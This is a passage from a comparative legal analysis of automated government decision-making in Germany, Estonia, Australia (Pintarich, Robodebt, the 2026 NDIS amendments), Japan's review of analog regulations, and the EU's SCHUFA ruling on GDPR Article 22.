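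German drafters can similarly avoid the bar on automating discretion by removing the judgment from the main rule. Under the Fiscal Code, the surcharge for paying tax late is 1% of the rounded sum owed for each month or part of a month. It arises by law, so there is no decision to automate. A waiver on grounds of fairness is a separate, discretionary decision. This division is sensible because it leaves the calculation to a computer and the hard cases to a person. But the bar also gives a legislature that wants automation a reason to remove discretion from the statute, and section 35a does not require it to keep a waiver.

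### Can fixed rules exercise discretion?

Adamson argues that the gardener's penalty can be automated because discretion can be standardised. The ministry gives the program concrete rules on which factors it may consider, such as the length of the delay and whether it has happened before, and in simple cases, she says, the result is a discretionary decision. ERR raised the objection that a decision made without regard to personal circumstances is no longer discretionary in the strict sense. Adamson disagreed and pointed to the hearing.

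Pilving's remark about instructions is the best support for her view. An official with 5,000 late payers doesn't weigh each one afresh. She uses a table, perhaps the same one the program uses, and courts in all three countries expect authorities to treat like cases alike. If applying the table is a lawful way for the official to use discretion, it is hard to see why that changes when a computer applies it, and the computer at least won't be harsher on some days than on others.

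An official may, and sometimes must, depart from the table. Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act, published in translation by the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, requires an authority with discretion to consider the relevant facts and legitimate interests. A program can use only the facts it has fields for, and in the forestry case nobody had thought to include one for the green network.

The disagreement over whether fixed rules exercise discretion or abolish it is partly about what counts as the decision. The program alone leaves no room for discretion, because it only applies choices someone made when setting the 5% and the doubling. If there is also a hearing, and an official is free to ignore the table, the process as a whole can involve real discretion, because facts the table omits can still affect the outcome. This works for late payments, where a few facts settle most cases and the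 person who gets the letter is the one who knows of any exception. It works badly for felling permits, because a forest owner has no reason to point out that his trees connect two habitats, and the people who would object are not asked.

The hearing has to work even for penalties. If hardly anyone replies within 10 to 14 days, whether because they are ill or because the letter is hard to follow, nearly everyone gets the penalty set in the table. Austria has gone further than Estonia in what it allows, but has also made automated decisions easier to cancel. In September 2026 its lower house voted to permit fully automated decisions even where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment, as Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports. The recipient can object within two weeks without giving any reason, and the objection cancels the decision retroactively. An opposition member complained that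 this is the only protection. It is strong protection against a penalty, which the recipient wants cancelled, but does much less for someone whose application the computer has refused, since cancelling a refusal doesn't grant the application.

The second problem with fixed rules, which a hearing doesn't solve, is that parliament didn't write them. Parliament could have enacted 5% after 30 days, but it gave the agency a choice up to 10%. A rule in the code turns that choice into a general tariff that no elected body has approved and that may not be public. Internal guidelines have always had this defect, but officials reduced it by sometimes departing from them. Estonia's requirement of a special Act partly remedies the problem, because parliament must at least name the decisions and lay down a procedure. How much this helps depends on how detailed those Acts turn out to be.

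The Estonian debate also covered discretionary decisions. When a committee member asked for examples that a machine might take, Pärnamägi answered that it was possible in principle in any field, provided the authority had a program able to make the reasoned choices in place of a person. A table of penalties can't make such choices, but a learning model might. Finland's definition of processing rules excludes such models, while the Estonian Act is deliberately technology-neutral. However, an Estonian agency would have to state the considerations behind a discretionary decision, and a model that produces only a score can't supply them. A language model can write fluent considerations for any outcome, so a court would have to find out whether they influenced the result.

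## Computer-made decisions in Australian statutes

Australia has no general law on automated decisions. Its federal parliament instead authorises them one Act at a time, adding a clause that lets a minister or agency head arrange for a computer program to decide. The program's decision counts as that person's own. In August 2026 parliament went further in an Act on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. That Act lets a program exercise discretion. Germany's general law rules this out, and Estonia allows it only where a special Act provides for it.

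### An officer who never sees the file

An early example is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which parliament added in 2001. It allows the Secretary, who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law. A decision made this way is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reports 46 instances of Acts that authorise automated decisions, in fields such as migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' benefits.

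The clause permits computers to make decisions and deems those decisions to be the Secretary's. The deeming matters because Australian remedies attach to officials and their decisions. For example, section 75(v) of the Constitution lets the High Court issue orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth", and a computer isn't one. Deeming gives the person affected an officer to sue and a decision to appeal against. But the clause determines only whose decision it is, so it doesn't make the Secretary personally liable for a mistake in a file she never saw.

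Some Acts also deal with the program's errors. Under the Migration Act, the minister may replace a computer's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly, but has no duty to consider doing so. The Attorney-General's Department notes that newer clauses usually come with more safeguards. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes those in the NDIS legislation:

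- The chief executive (CEO) of the agency that runs the scheme may replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new one to the day of the original.
- The CEO must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the CEO could lawfully do.
- If the law already requires a notice of the decision, the notice must disclose that a program made it.
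- The agency must publish which provisions it has automated, and report each year on the kinds of decisions that turned out wrong.

Unlike the power in the Migration Act, the NDIS power to replace a decision can also be used against the person concerned, because the "correct or preferable" decision may be less generous than the original.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

A tax case shows what can happen when no such clause applies. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest, and wanted the interest waived. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter accepting about A$839,000 if he paid by 30 January 2015. According to the letter, this figure included an estimate of the interest. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake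 and that he still owed interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the remaining interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court rejected this argument by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody at the tax office had considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision. The High Court refused to hear an appeal.

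Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to change because agencies increasingly decide without human thought, and that an authority should not be able to disown a clear letter sent in its name.

Where no deeming clause applies, the majority's reasoning means that neither recipients nor agencies can safely rely on automated output. A person who receives a favourable result can't hold the agency to it, as Mr Pintarich found. Someone refused may have nothing to challenge under the main judicial review statute, which covers "decisions". They could argue that their application is still pending, but they would then only be waiting for a decision again. The agency may also have failed to perform its duty to decide.

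Kerr's view seems fairer to the person who gets the letter, while the majority's view fits statutes that require an official to weigh something up. A later court could confine the ruling to its facts, because the officer in this case was supposed to consider the interest and didn't, whereas a system built to decide every case applies rules that someone has considered. Estonian courts have taken roughly this view of their authorities' software. Australian agencies can't count on their courts doing the same, so they ask parliament for a clause authorising computer-made decisions.

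Government agencies don't need statutory authority for every use of a computer. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a computer may allocate letters within an office without any statute. The disability department takes the same view of programs that only help an official to decide.

### Robodebt

Section 6A had been in force for about 15 years when the government launched the Online Compliance Intervention, which became known as Robodebt. The section treats a program's result as the Secretary's decision, but this did not make the scheme lawful, because the Secretary could not lawfully have made the same decisions herself.

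Robodebt searched for people who had received too much in benefits. Since 2001 the welfare agency had compared the income that recipients reported with averages of their annual tax records, and officials had assessed the discrepancies by hand until 2016, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Officials could ask for payslips or obtain records from the employer. Robodebt removed this manual assessment. The system wrote to recipients, who had to explain the discrepancy themselves, often for work done years earlier. If they did not reply or had no payslips, the system assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight and calculated a debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

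Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a job that lasts 13 fortnights, loses it, and claims benefits for the other 13. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200. (These rates are invented.)

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit due on real income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$200 |
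| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$200 |

While she is out of work, she reports no income and correctly receives 13 × A$600 = A$7,800. But the tax record shows only her annual total, which the system averages to A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would fall by A$400 (half of A$800), to A$200. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,200 that she does not owe. In many cases, the government also added a 10% penalty.

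Averaging was unlawful because, under social security law, these benefits were calculated from each fortnight's income. A person owed a debt only if they had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, and an annual total cannot prove that unless they earned the same amount throughout the year. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that the information behind her debt could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed it.

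The software worked as intended, but its designers had built it to apply the wrong legal test. Officials had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the Act. An official checking a file by hand might have made the same mistake, but would probably have asked for a payslip first.

According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on the class action, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and cancelled the outstanding debts. It also paid A$112 million in a settlement, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

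A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Two mothers had told it that their sons took their own lives after receiving debt notices. Two of its 57 recommendations concerned automation in general:

- The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. People should have a clear route to a review, departments should explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.
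- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

These recommendations fit the facts of Robodebt well, because anyone who could read the scheme's rules would have seen the averaging.

### The general framework

The government agreed to consider both proposals, and in November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on a framework. The paper describes the existing clauses as inconsistent because some only authorise computer-made decisions while others include safeguards. The risks it lists include bias, coding errors, loss of staff skills and inflexible use of discretion.

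No reform had followed by the time the disability bill reached parliament. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) noted on 29 May that the government had published neither a report nor recommendations since the consultation. The existing clauses still apply. A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will start requiring organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people.

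The lack of a framework has practical consequences. Brennan and colleagues point to a system that suspends and cancels payments to jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over cancellation, but nobody updated the system, which kept cancelling payments automatically. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that these cancellations, which affected nearly 1,000 people, were unlawful. No federal rule required the department to check its software when the statute changed, whereas Finland's 2023 reform requires such a check when an authority's procedure changes.

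### The disability insurance Act and discretion

The government introduced its disability bill on 14 May 2026, mainly to slow growth in NDIS spending. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March, and its cost had risen by 11.3% in a year, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The bill dealt with automation in one part of one schedule.

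Under the new section 59B, the CEO may arrange for computer programs to act under certain provisions, even when this involves "a discretion being exercised", an evaluative judgment, or "a state of mind being formed". Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised computer programs to exercise discretion.

The phrase about a state of mind appears to be a response to Pintarich. Section 45A of the disability Act forbids payment of a claim unless the CEO is satisfied that it meets formal conditions, such as the time limit. Checking a date takes no judgment, but being satisfied is a state of mind, so a computer needs legal authorisation to do even this check. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, too many for its staff to check individually. The government therefore has a strong case for automating these checks, but this doesn't explain why the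 Act also has to cover discretionary decisions.

The government responds that the Act does not really automate discretion. Section 59D requires the CEO to issue a "standard operating procedure" before a program takes a step that involves judgment. The procedure lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from them. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case that doesn't fit goes to an official. In the disability department's example, a program could approve a claim for a piece of equipment if the equipment is priced below a threshold, is on an approved list and matches the participant's plan.

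This is close to the Estonian ministry's argument that fixed rules can standardise discretion, and it has the same difficulty. Under Australian judicial review law, an official who applies a policy without regard to the merits of the case uses a discretionary power improperly. Under section 59D, the CEO must settle in advance how the program must "always" decide. For the listed circumstances, the Act therefore permits an inflexibility that would otherwise be a ground for setting the decision aside. This does little harm when an inexpensive handrail is approved in seconds, but it is more serious when a request is refused.

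Brennan and colleagues would therefore generally ban automating decisions that require discretion, evaluative judgment or a state of mind, except where the result clearly benefits the person. They objected that every example in the original memorandum was a rejected claim, though the equipment example in the July version is an approval. Their distinction between approvals and refusals is sensible, but taken literally, their ban would require an official to confirm the date on every late claim before the agency refused it. Parliament could have met both concerns by letting a program be "satisfied" of plain facts but not exercise real discretion.

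### Which decisions the program may take

The Act lists four sections under which the CEO may automate decisions. Three concern claims and payments, and the fourth, section 33, governs what goes into a participant's plan under the older planning rules. The disability department says it wants a program to sort supports into groups, which is clerical work, but the Act lists the whole section. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) warned that the bill would let a computer decide a person's support needs and access to funding. For the listed sections, this warning describes more automation than the government says it plans, but not clearly more than the text allows.

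The minister can also add any other provision of the disability Act by an instrument that either house of parliament may disallow. If the provision involves judgment, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate", which the Act does not define. The department is considering adding checks of age and residence, and some use of computers in the new planning system, which it is still designing. It presents the power as cautious because it listed only provisions for which it already knew how the whole process would work. Brennan and colleagues argue instead that parliament should not authorise a system in advance if the government can't yet show that it works. Their objection seems right for provisions that involve judgment, but a disallowable instrument is probably enough for an age check.

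### A late claim

From 1 December 2026, claims must be made within 90 days of the work, except in exceptional circumstances. A man who spends two months in hospital and claims A$400 for a support worker 97 days after the work was done would need to rely on that exception.

Deciding whether a hospital stay is exceptional takes judgment, so the program should pass the claim to an official. It can do that only if the form has a space for the claimant's reason and the standard operating procedure treats an entry there as grounds for referral. If the CEO's staff did not think of this, the program compares two dates and refuses the claim, and the law treats the refusal as the CEO's own. The claimant then has three options.

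1. He can seek a review if the Act provides one for this kind of decision. The automation clauses keep existing review rights but create no new ones. Brennan and colleagues feared that deeming would block internal review, because the CEO may not review a decision the CEO was involved in making. Section 59B(6) lifts that bar for computer-made decisions, which seems to answer the objection.
2. He can complain to the agency and hope that the CEO replaces the decision. Only the CEO can use this power, which cannot be delegated to staff, and nothing obliges the CEO to consider his request. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck. The department defends the ban on delegation as a way of keeping responsibility at the top. That is a good reason for making the CEO approve each automated system, but a poor one for preventing an official from correcting a A$400 mistake.
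3. He can go to court, which would cost far more than A$400. He also can't win merely by showing that nobody tested the program or that the notice failed to mention it, because under section 59E neither failure makes the decision invalid. He has to show an error in the decision itself.

The department justifies the third point by the number of claims. If one missed test invalidated every payment since the system's last update, thousands of people could lose certainty about money they had already spent. This concern is fair for payments but applies much less to refusals, because an invalid refusal would only require the agency to reconsider the claim. The department's memorandum attaches no such protection to section 59D, so a refusal that contradicts the published procedure may be easier to challenge.

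### How the bill became law

A Senate committee received almost 5,000 submissions, most of them against the bill as it stood, but its only recommendation was that parliament pass it, according to The Medical Republic's *NDIS amendments "too far, too fast"*. Most of the political argument was about spending and eligibility. Jordan Steele-John of the Greens attacked the "vast new powers" the bill gave the minister. The conservative Coalition said in April that it would support sensible reforms but wanted more detail. People with Disability Australia asked for a prohibition on automation in its supplementary submission, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

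The critics won one change to the automation clauses. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the House of Representatives agreed on 1 July that the CEO must publish certain arrangements on the agency's website at least seven days before they start. This requirement applies to the standard operating procedures, according to the memorandum. Seven days is enough time to read a procedure but hardly enough to get a flaw corrected, and parliament cannot disallow the procedure.

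The Coalition then made its Senate votes conditional on an unrelated tax concession, according to abilityNEWS (2026), and the Senate passed the bill with 63 amendments. Parliament finished passing the bill on 19 August, and it became law the next day (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*). The automation clauses took effect a week later.

*Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, summarises amendments that add protection against wrongful debts but do not change the automation clauses. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and explain any decision to recover the money. Robodebt also gave people a chance to reply, so the strength of this protection depends heavily on who has to prove what. The Act makes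 participants keep records of their claims for three years, and a missing record can itself create a debt. The Senate amended this to let people offer other evidence that they received the support. Debt recovery is not among the sections listed for automation, but the minister could add it.

The duty to report on the programs' wrong decisions applies only to reporting periods that begin after the clauses took effect. For an agency that reports by financial year, the first such period starts in July 2027, so the first public report is due in late 2028. It must describe the "kinds" of decisions that the CEO replaced or found to be wrong, but need not give their number.

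## Japan's review of rules that require a person to look or be present

Japan's government searched all its national law at once for rules that require a person to look at something, be somewhere or put up a sheet of paper, whereas the countries described so far rewrote one field of law, or one kind of decision, at a time. It calls these rules "analog regulations", and they cover bridges, boilers, nightclubs, waste sites and much else. Their drafters seldom meant to exclude machines. An official told the committee that oversees the review that nobody had the technology when the rules were written, so someone had to go and look.

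### How the search worked

A government commission that sat from November 2021 to October 2023 directed the review, together with the Digital Agency, the body that leads the government's digital reforms. Officials did most of the searching by hand, and ministries reported some of their own rules. They looked for seven kinds of requirement, and added rules that name a storage medium such as the floppy disk, plus some requests from business. They also graded each rule by how much technology it allowed:

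- In Phase 1 the rule requires the human or paper method.
- In Phase 2 it allows digital means.
- In Phase 3 digital means are the normal method.

A working group began questioning the ministries in March 2022, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee Working Group (4th)* (2022). The official in charge of rivers admitted that the inspection guideline for levees still called for visual checks, although his ministry already used drones and laser scanners. By contrast, the parks officials' rule already allowed inspection by eye "or by other appropriate methods".

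In December 2022 the government published a roadmap that gives each provision's ministry, category, current phase, target phase and deadline. If a ministry misses a deadline, it has to explain why and set a new one.

The search identified 9,669 provisions in laws and the orders made under them. (Later tables show 9,671 because two provisions have two deadlines each, according to the Digital Agency (2024).) Another 2,534 were in ministerial notifications and circulars. The position on 30 September 2025, from the Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025), a progress report, was as follows:

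| What the rule requires | Provisions found | No change needed | Change needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual check | 3,546 | 1,548 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | 161 | 20 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | 1,495 | 322 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Permanent or full-time presence | 1,371 | 351 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Face-to-face training | 627 | 30 | 597 | 585 |
| Written posting | 1,119 | 254 | 865 | 780 |
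| Visit to an office to read documents | 1,748 | 457 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disk or similar medium | 2,095 | 1,061 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other requests from business | 43 | 0 | 43 | 39 |
| Total | 12,205 | 4,043 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

By April 2026, 8,038 provisions had been finished, according to minutes in the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (10th Meeting)* (2026). The agency expected to finish 99.7% by the end of May, leaving about 25. Most of the late provisions concerned service by public notice, the procedure for serving a document on someone the authority can't find. Under the old rules, the authority pinned the notice to a bulletin board. Since 21 May, it has had to publish the notice on the internet and show it on the board or on a computer in its office.

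### What counts as finished

The public notice rules got new wording, but many other provisions did not, and the totals combine both kinds. The totals also do not show how many of the 4,043 unchanged provisions already allowed technology and how many the government kept because it wanted a person present.

The Digital Agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る見直し方針のフォローアップ（令和６年度６月見直し期限）* (2024) lists individual provisions and includes an example of each treatment. The agriculture ministry's standard for laminated wood required graders to sort the wood by eye. In July 2023 the ministry amended the standard itself to permit digital technology. A health ministry standard requires a society of radiation oncologists to "visit" a hospital to survey it. In March 2024 the health ministry issued an office notice that also allows the society to do the survey by e-mail or video call.

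A notice sets out how a ministry interprets a rule, for officials and businesses to follow, but it doesn't bind the courts. It can't change the rule, so video calls are lawful only if the existing wording already allowed them. That makes a notice weaker than any of the four drafting techniques, including deeming clauses, which all change the statute. A notice can still help a business that would otherwise not buy a drone for fear of breaking an ambiguous rule. Ministries can also include technical detail in a notice and update it quickly. The environment ministry listed eight technologies that operators may use to inspect retaining walls at landfill sites, and the health ministry's notice on boilers specifies which technology is acceptable in which case. Operators can plan more easily with this detail than with a general statement that digital means are allowed.

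Some finished entries changed very little. Bars and clubs that open late have to take measures against customers who cause a nuisance. The police notice of March 2024 allows web cameras "together with" patrols by people, so the patrols stay (Digital Agency, *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ（令和５年度３月見直し期限）*, 2024). Another entry concerns the law against flying drones over important sites. The roadmap called for a notice, but the police treated the entry as complete because the transport ministry and the Digital Agency had agreed that a parallel aviation rule did not need one (Digital Agency, *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ（令和６年度６月見直し期限）*, 2024).

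The form the Digital Agency gives local governments for reviewing their own rules is more informative. It has separate codes for amending the text, clarifying it by notice and changing only the practice, as well as for rules that should stay as they are and rules that no available technology can satisfy. National totals sorted this way would answer most of the questions above.

### Testing the replacements

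The ministries saw no need to test anything for about 8,600 of the 9,669 provisions. The other 1,043 were mostly safety rules, and the ministries wanted to know whether a machine would be at least as accurate as a person. According to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform (Part 3)* (2025), the agency took on 457 of these and left 586 to the ministries. The agency's main programme had 32 projects and cost about ¥4.5 billion.

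The Japan Building Equipment and Elevator Center tested whether drones could replace the visual inspection of roller coasters and Ferris wheels. It found the drone's results at least as accurate as those of a human inspection. The drone was also cheaper for high places, where inspectors otherwise have to put up scaffolding after the park closes. The center then proposed changing "visual inspection" to "visual inspection, etc." in nine places. The Digital Agency's *Digital System Reform Study Meeting (6th)* (2024) gives no error rates for either method, so the size of any advantage in accuracy is unknown. The result also covers only what an inspector checks by eye, while the proposed wording would allow other, untested methods.

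Staff at a hydroelectric plant in Oita prefecture patrol the plant and read its analog instruments by eye. A project there tested a company's image recognition system for doing this remotely. The system read 83.7% of the values, so a plant that relied on it alone would be missing about one in six. For the values it could read, the error was 0.7%, which the project team judged equal to that of a person on site. The system had trouble with instruments in the dark, which better lighting might solve. Remote reading also can't replace everything a patrol does. River officials had told the working group that their patrols sometimes detect a problem by its smell.

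For 41 of about 460 provisions, the agency twice invited companies to propose a replacement and got no usable answer. Suitable technology often seemed to exist, but the market for each specialised inspection was too small for companies to adapt it, even if the law allowed its use. Sensors were also hard to use in some of the places, such as ships, private homes and underground spaces.

The ministries reported that they had dealt with 98% of their 586 provisions. In 37.7% of these cases, about 220 provisions, they had decided that no test was needed after all, usually because the new method was a video call. Skipping the test seems fair for an interview or a meeting, but for looking at a physical object, it depends on what the camera can show.

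### Pipes in Machida

The rule on pipes in buildings is an example of how a change of wording affects inspectors. Article 12 of the Building Standards Act requires owners to have building equipment inspected regularly, including rainwater pipes and the pipes around toilets.

1. Under the old rule, the inspector had to check the pipes by eye for damage, corrosion and deterioration.
2. The review made clear that the inspector may also use a method similar to looking. That raised the question of which methods are similar enough.
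3. The Digital Agency and Machida, a city in the western part of Tokyo, tested X-rays and endoscopes on the pipes of a civic center, a nursery school and a gymnasium of different ages. An inspector's eye sees only the outside of a pipe. The instruments also showed rust and scale on the inside, and the back of pipes that nobody could see.
4. The project concluded that these methods are useful as methods similar to looking, so an inspector can now use them.

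In practice, the city had examined a sample of its pipes by eye and then replaced all of them after a fixed number of years, including the sound ones. With the new results, it could replace only the damaged ones. The agency expects this to save up to several hundred million yen, depending on the building, and Machida has nearly 50 such buildings. The main gain in this case came from seeing more of the pipes' condition, and a person is still needed to take and interpret the X-rays.

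### Checking new bills

Since late 2022 the Digital Agency has examined every government bill before it goes to parliament, to keep analog rules out of new law. The standard is Article 37 of the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society, added in 2023, which requires the government to take the measures needed to keep regulations from hindering the effective use of information technology. An official reviews each provision that may contain an analog rule with the ministry responsible. The ministry must show that the provision is in Phase 2 or 3, or explain why technology would be hard to use.

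In the six sessions up to the ordinary session of 2025, the agency checked 224 bills and found 361 suspect provisions. It accepted that technology was hard to use in only eight cases. The 2025 ordinary session alone accounted for 140 of the provisions, and the ministries resolved 136 of those, mainly by promising to issue notices when the laws took effect. A new statute can therefore still contain the old kind of wording, while permission to use technology appears in a separate document. The extraordinary session later that year had one suspect provision, about stationing a weather forecaster, and the ministry arranged for the forecaster to work online.

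The remaining four provisions from the 2025 ordinary session stay in Phase 1 because they govern on-site inspections of people who may be breaking the law and could evade the inspection or destroy evidence. The Digital Agency explains in *The Digital System Reform Review committee (9th meeting)* (2025) that officials have to enter the premises and secure the actual items in such cases. The reasoning is sound, because on a video call the person under inspection usually holds the camera and chooses what it shows.

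The limits of this exception are harder to define. The environment ministry promotes web cameras for inspecting industrial waste facilities because they need fewer staff, but operators of these facilities can also have good reasons to hide things. Perhaps the ministry means the cameras for routine visits, with officials going in person once they suspect something, but routine visits are one way officials come to suspect something.

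Estonia's government proposed to consider technology earlier in the process than Japan does. Under its planned amendment to the rules on legislative drafting, officials would have to consider automation or AI in the first document on any new law, before a draft exists, according to Lehtmets (2026), in *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process*. They could still answer "no", and the proposal doesn't prescribe how to decide. According to the memorandum on the proposal, the change will mean more work for civil servants. Japan's check is narrower, because it only removes obstacles to technology, but it is stricter because a ministry has to change its plans or justify them, whereas an Estonian official could presumably comply with a paragraph of boilerplate. In March 2026 the amendment was still in public consultation and was planned to take effect on 1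 May. Whether it did is unconfirmed.

### Does a finished rule mean a better inspection?

The 98% measures permission. It would be the same if nobody had bought a single drone.

The law was not what held people back from inspecting sewers with digital technology. According to the Digital Agency, operators were free to do so before the review began, but interest rose sharply only after a road collapsed in the city of Yashio in January 2025. More than 400 people then joined an online event on surveys to prevent such collapses, while the agency's own earlier events had drawn fewer than 100.

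Local governments told the agency that news of the changes often did not reach the people who do the work, and sometimes not even the department in charge of the rule. The agency reviewed how ministries had announced their changes, found few good examples, and in May 2025 asked all ministries to do better. A drawback of making changes through notices is that an inspector who looks up only the statute will still find the old wording.

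There is some evidence of adoption:

- Local bodies use satellite images to confirm that farmers have planted the crops for which they claim subsidies, a check that people used to make in the field. By April 2026 more than 60 local agricultural councils and 20 municipalities had paid contracts for this, not counting trials. Minami-Soma, a city in Fukushima prefecture, found the checks more accurate and quicker for its surveyors, according to the Digital Agency (2026).
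- Kimitsu, a city near Tokyo, inspects road bridges with drones where the rules used to require a close look by eye. It has cut its outsourcing costs and the time inspections take.
- The agency runs a catalogue of products that can replace analog methods, with 226 entries in December 2025. In a survey of the companies listed, 80% had examples of use, according to the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform, Part 4* (2026).

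The satellite contracts are the best of this evidence because somebody is paying for the service. But Japan has more than 1,700 municipalities, and the agency picked the two cities as success stories. The survey asked sellers, who have a reason to say they have customers. One example of use doesn't show how common a product is.

Local governments carry out many of the inspections and have their own rules. The national review did not change those rules, and the government can't easily force local governments to change them. At the end of March 2026, 34% of local governments had reviewed their rules or were doing so, up from 23% a year earlier. The agency wants more than half to do so by March 2027, but small towns and villages lag behind. To reduce the work, it has published a tool that searches ordinances for typical phrases, and prompts for a language model to draft a classification of each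 one. The agency warns that the model can make things up and that its output is only a draft.

There is less evidence on safety. The trials took place before adoption, and nobody seems to record errors made afterwards. At the committee's December 2025 meeting, a member said users had reported that the technology could do the job but was not accurate enough, so people often had to go back to the old method. The member asked whether such reports lead to any improvement. It is also unclear who pays when a machine misses a crack. Many companies in the catalogue told the agency that they offered almost no compensation, and many either did not test their products for security weaknesses or tested them by their own standards.

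The trials suggest that drones and X-rays can find defects that people miss, and they spare inspectors dangerous climbs. But the number of finished provisions doesn't show whether inspections have become better or worse. Judging that would require figures such as the defects that each method finds on the same bridges, or the accidents on rides before and after the switch to drones.

In the government's own policy evaluation, outside experts suggested that local governments might know the effects of the reform, and that the agency should consult them and consider setting measurable outcomes. According to the Digital Agency's *デジタル庁における政策評価の結果及び政策への反映状況*, the agency responded with another count of reviews, a survey of how many local governments had reviewed their rules. In March 2026 a member of its technology committee wanted figures on the money and labour saved, and an official said the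 agency would like to verify the effects "at some point". A month later another adviser proposed indicators for use and cost-effectiveness, and the official in charge replied that he had no specific ideas on this yet. On 28 September the agency stopped updating its public record of the review, the *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard*.

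## Decisions that a person signs but a machine shapes

Most of the rules on automated decisions described so far apply only when no person takes part. Many authorities instead make partly automated decisions, which an official issues on the basis of a program's draft, score, sorting or recommendation.

When an official signs a decision that a machine shaped, the applicant can lose two protections. The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, because a person signed. If the official only glanced at the screen, the applicant also loses the protection that a human decision was supposed to give. An authority also has a reason to keep a nominal signature, since this lets it avoid the duties that come with full automation.

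Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, a signature alone does not take a decision outside the article, although a literal reading would allow that. An official who routinely applies the machine's output, with no real influence on the result, does not count as taking part. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they don't specify how often an official may agree with the machine before the agreement looks routine.

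### A credit score as a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about credit scoring. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, such as banks, make the decisions.

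The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), sets out three conditions for Article 22:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that the calculation of the score did.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

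The score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the score normally determines the outcome, Article 22 applies to it even when a loan officer reads every file and signs the decision.

The Court mainly wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone made the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have to explain the score but could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

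Article 22 lists no minimum safeguards for decisions that a statute authorises. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on a recital to require at least the same rights for these decisions as under the contract and consent exceptions, including human intervention. That strengthens the doubts about Sweden's clause, which gives no right to a human reviewer.

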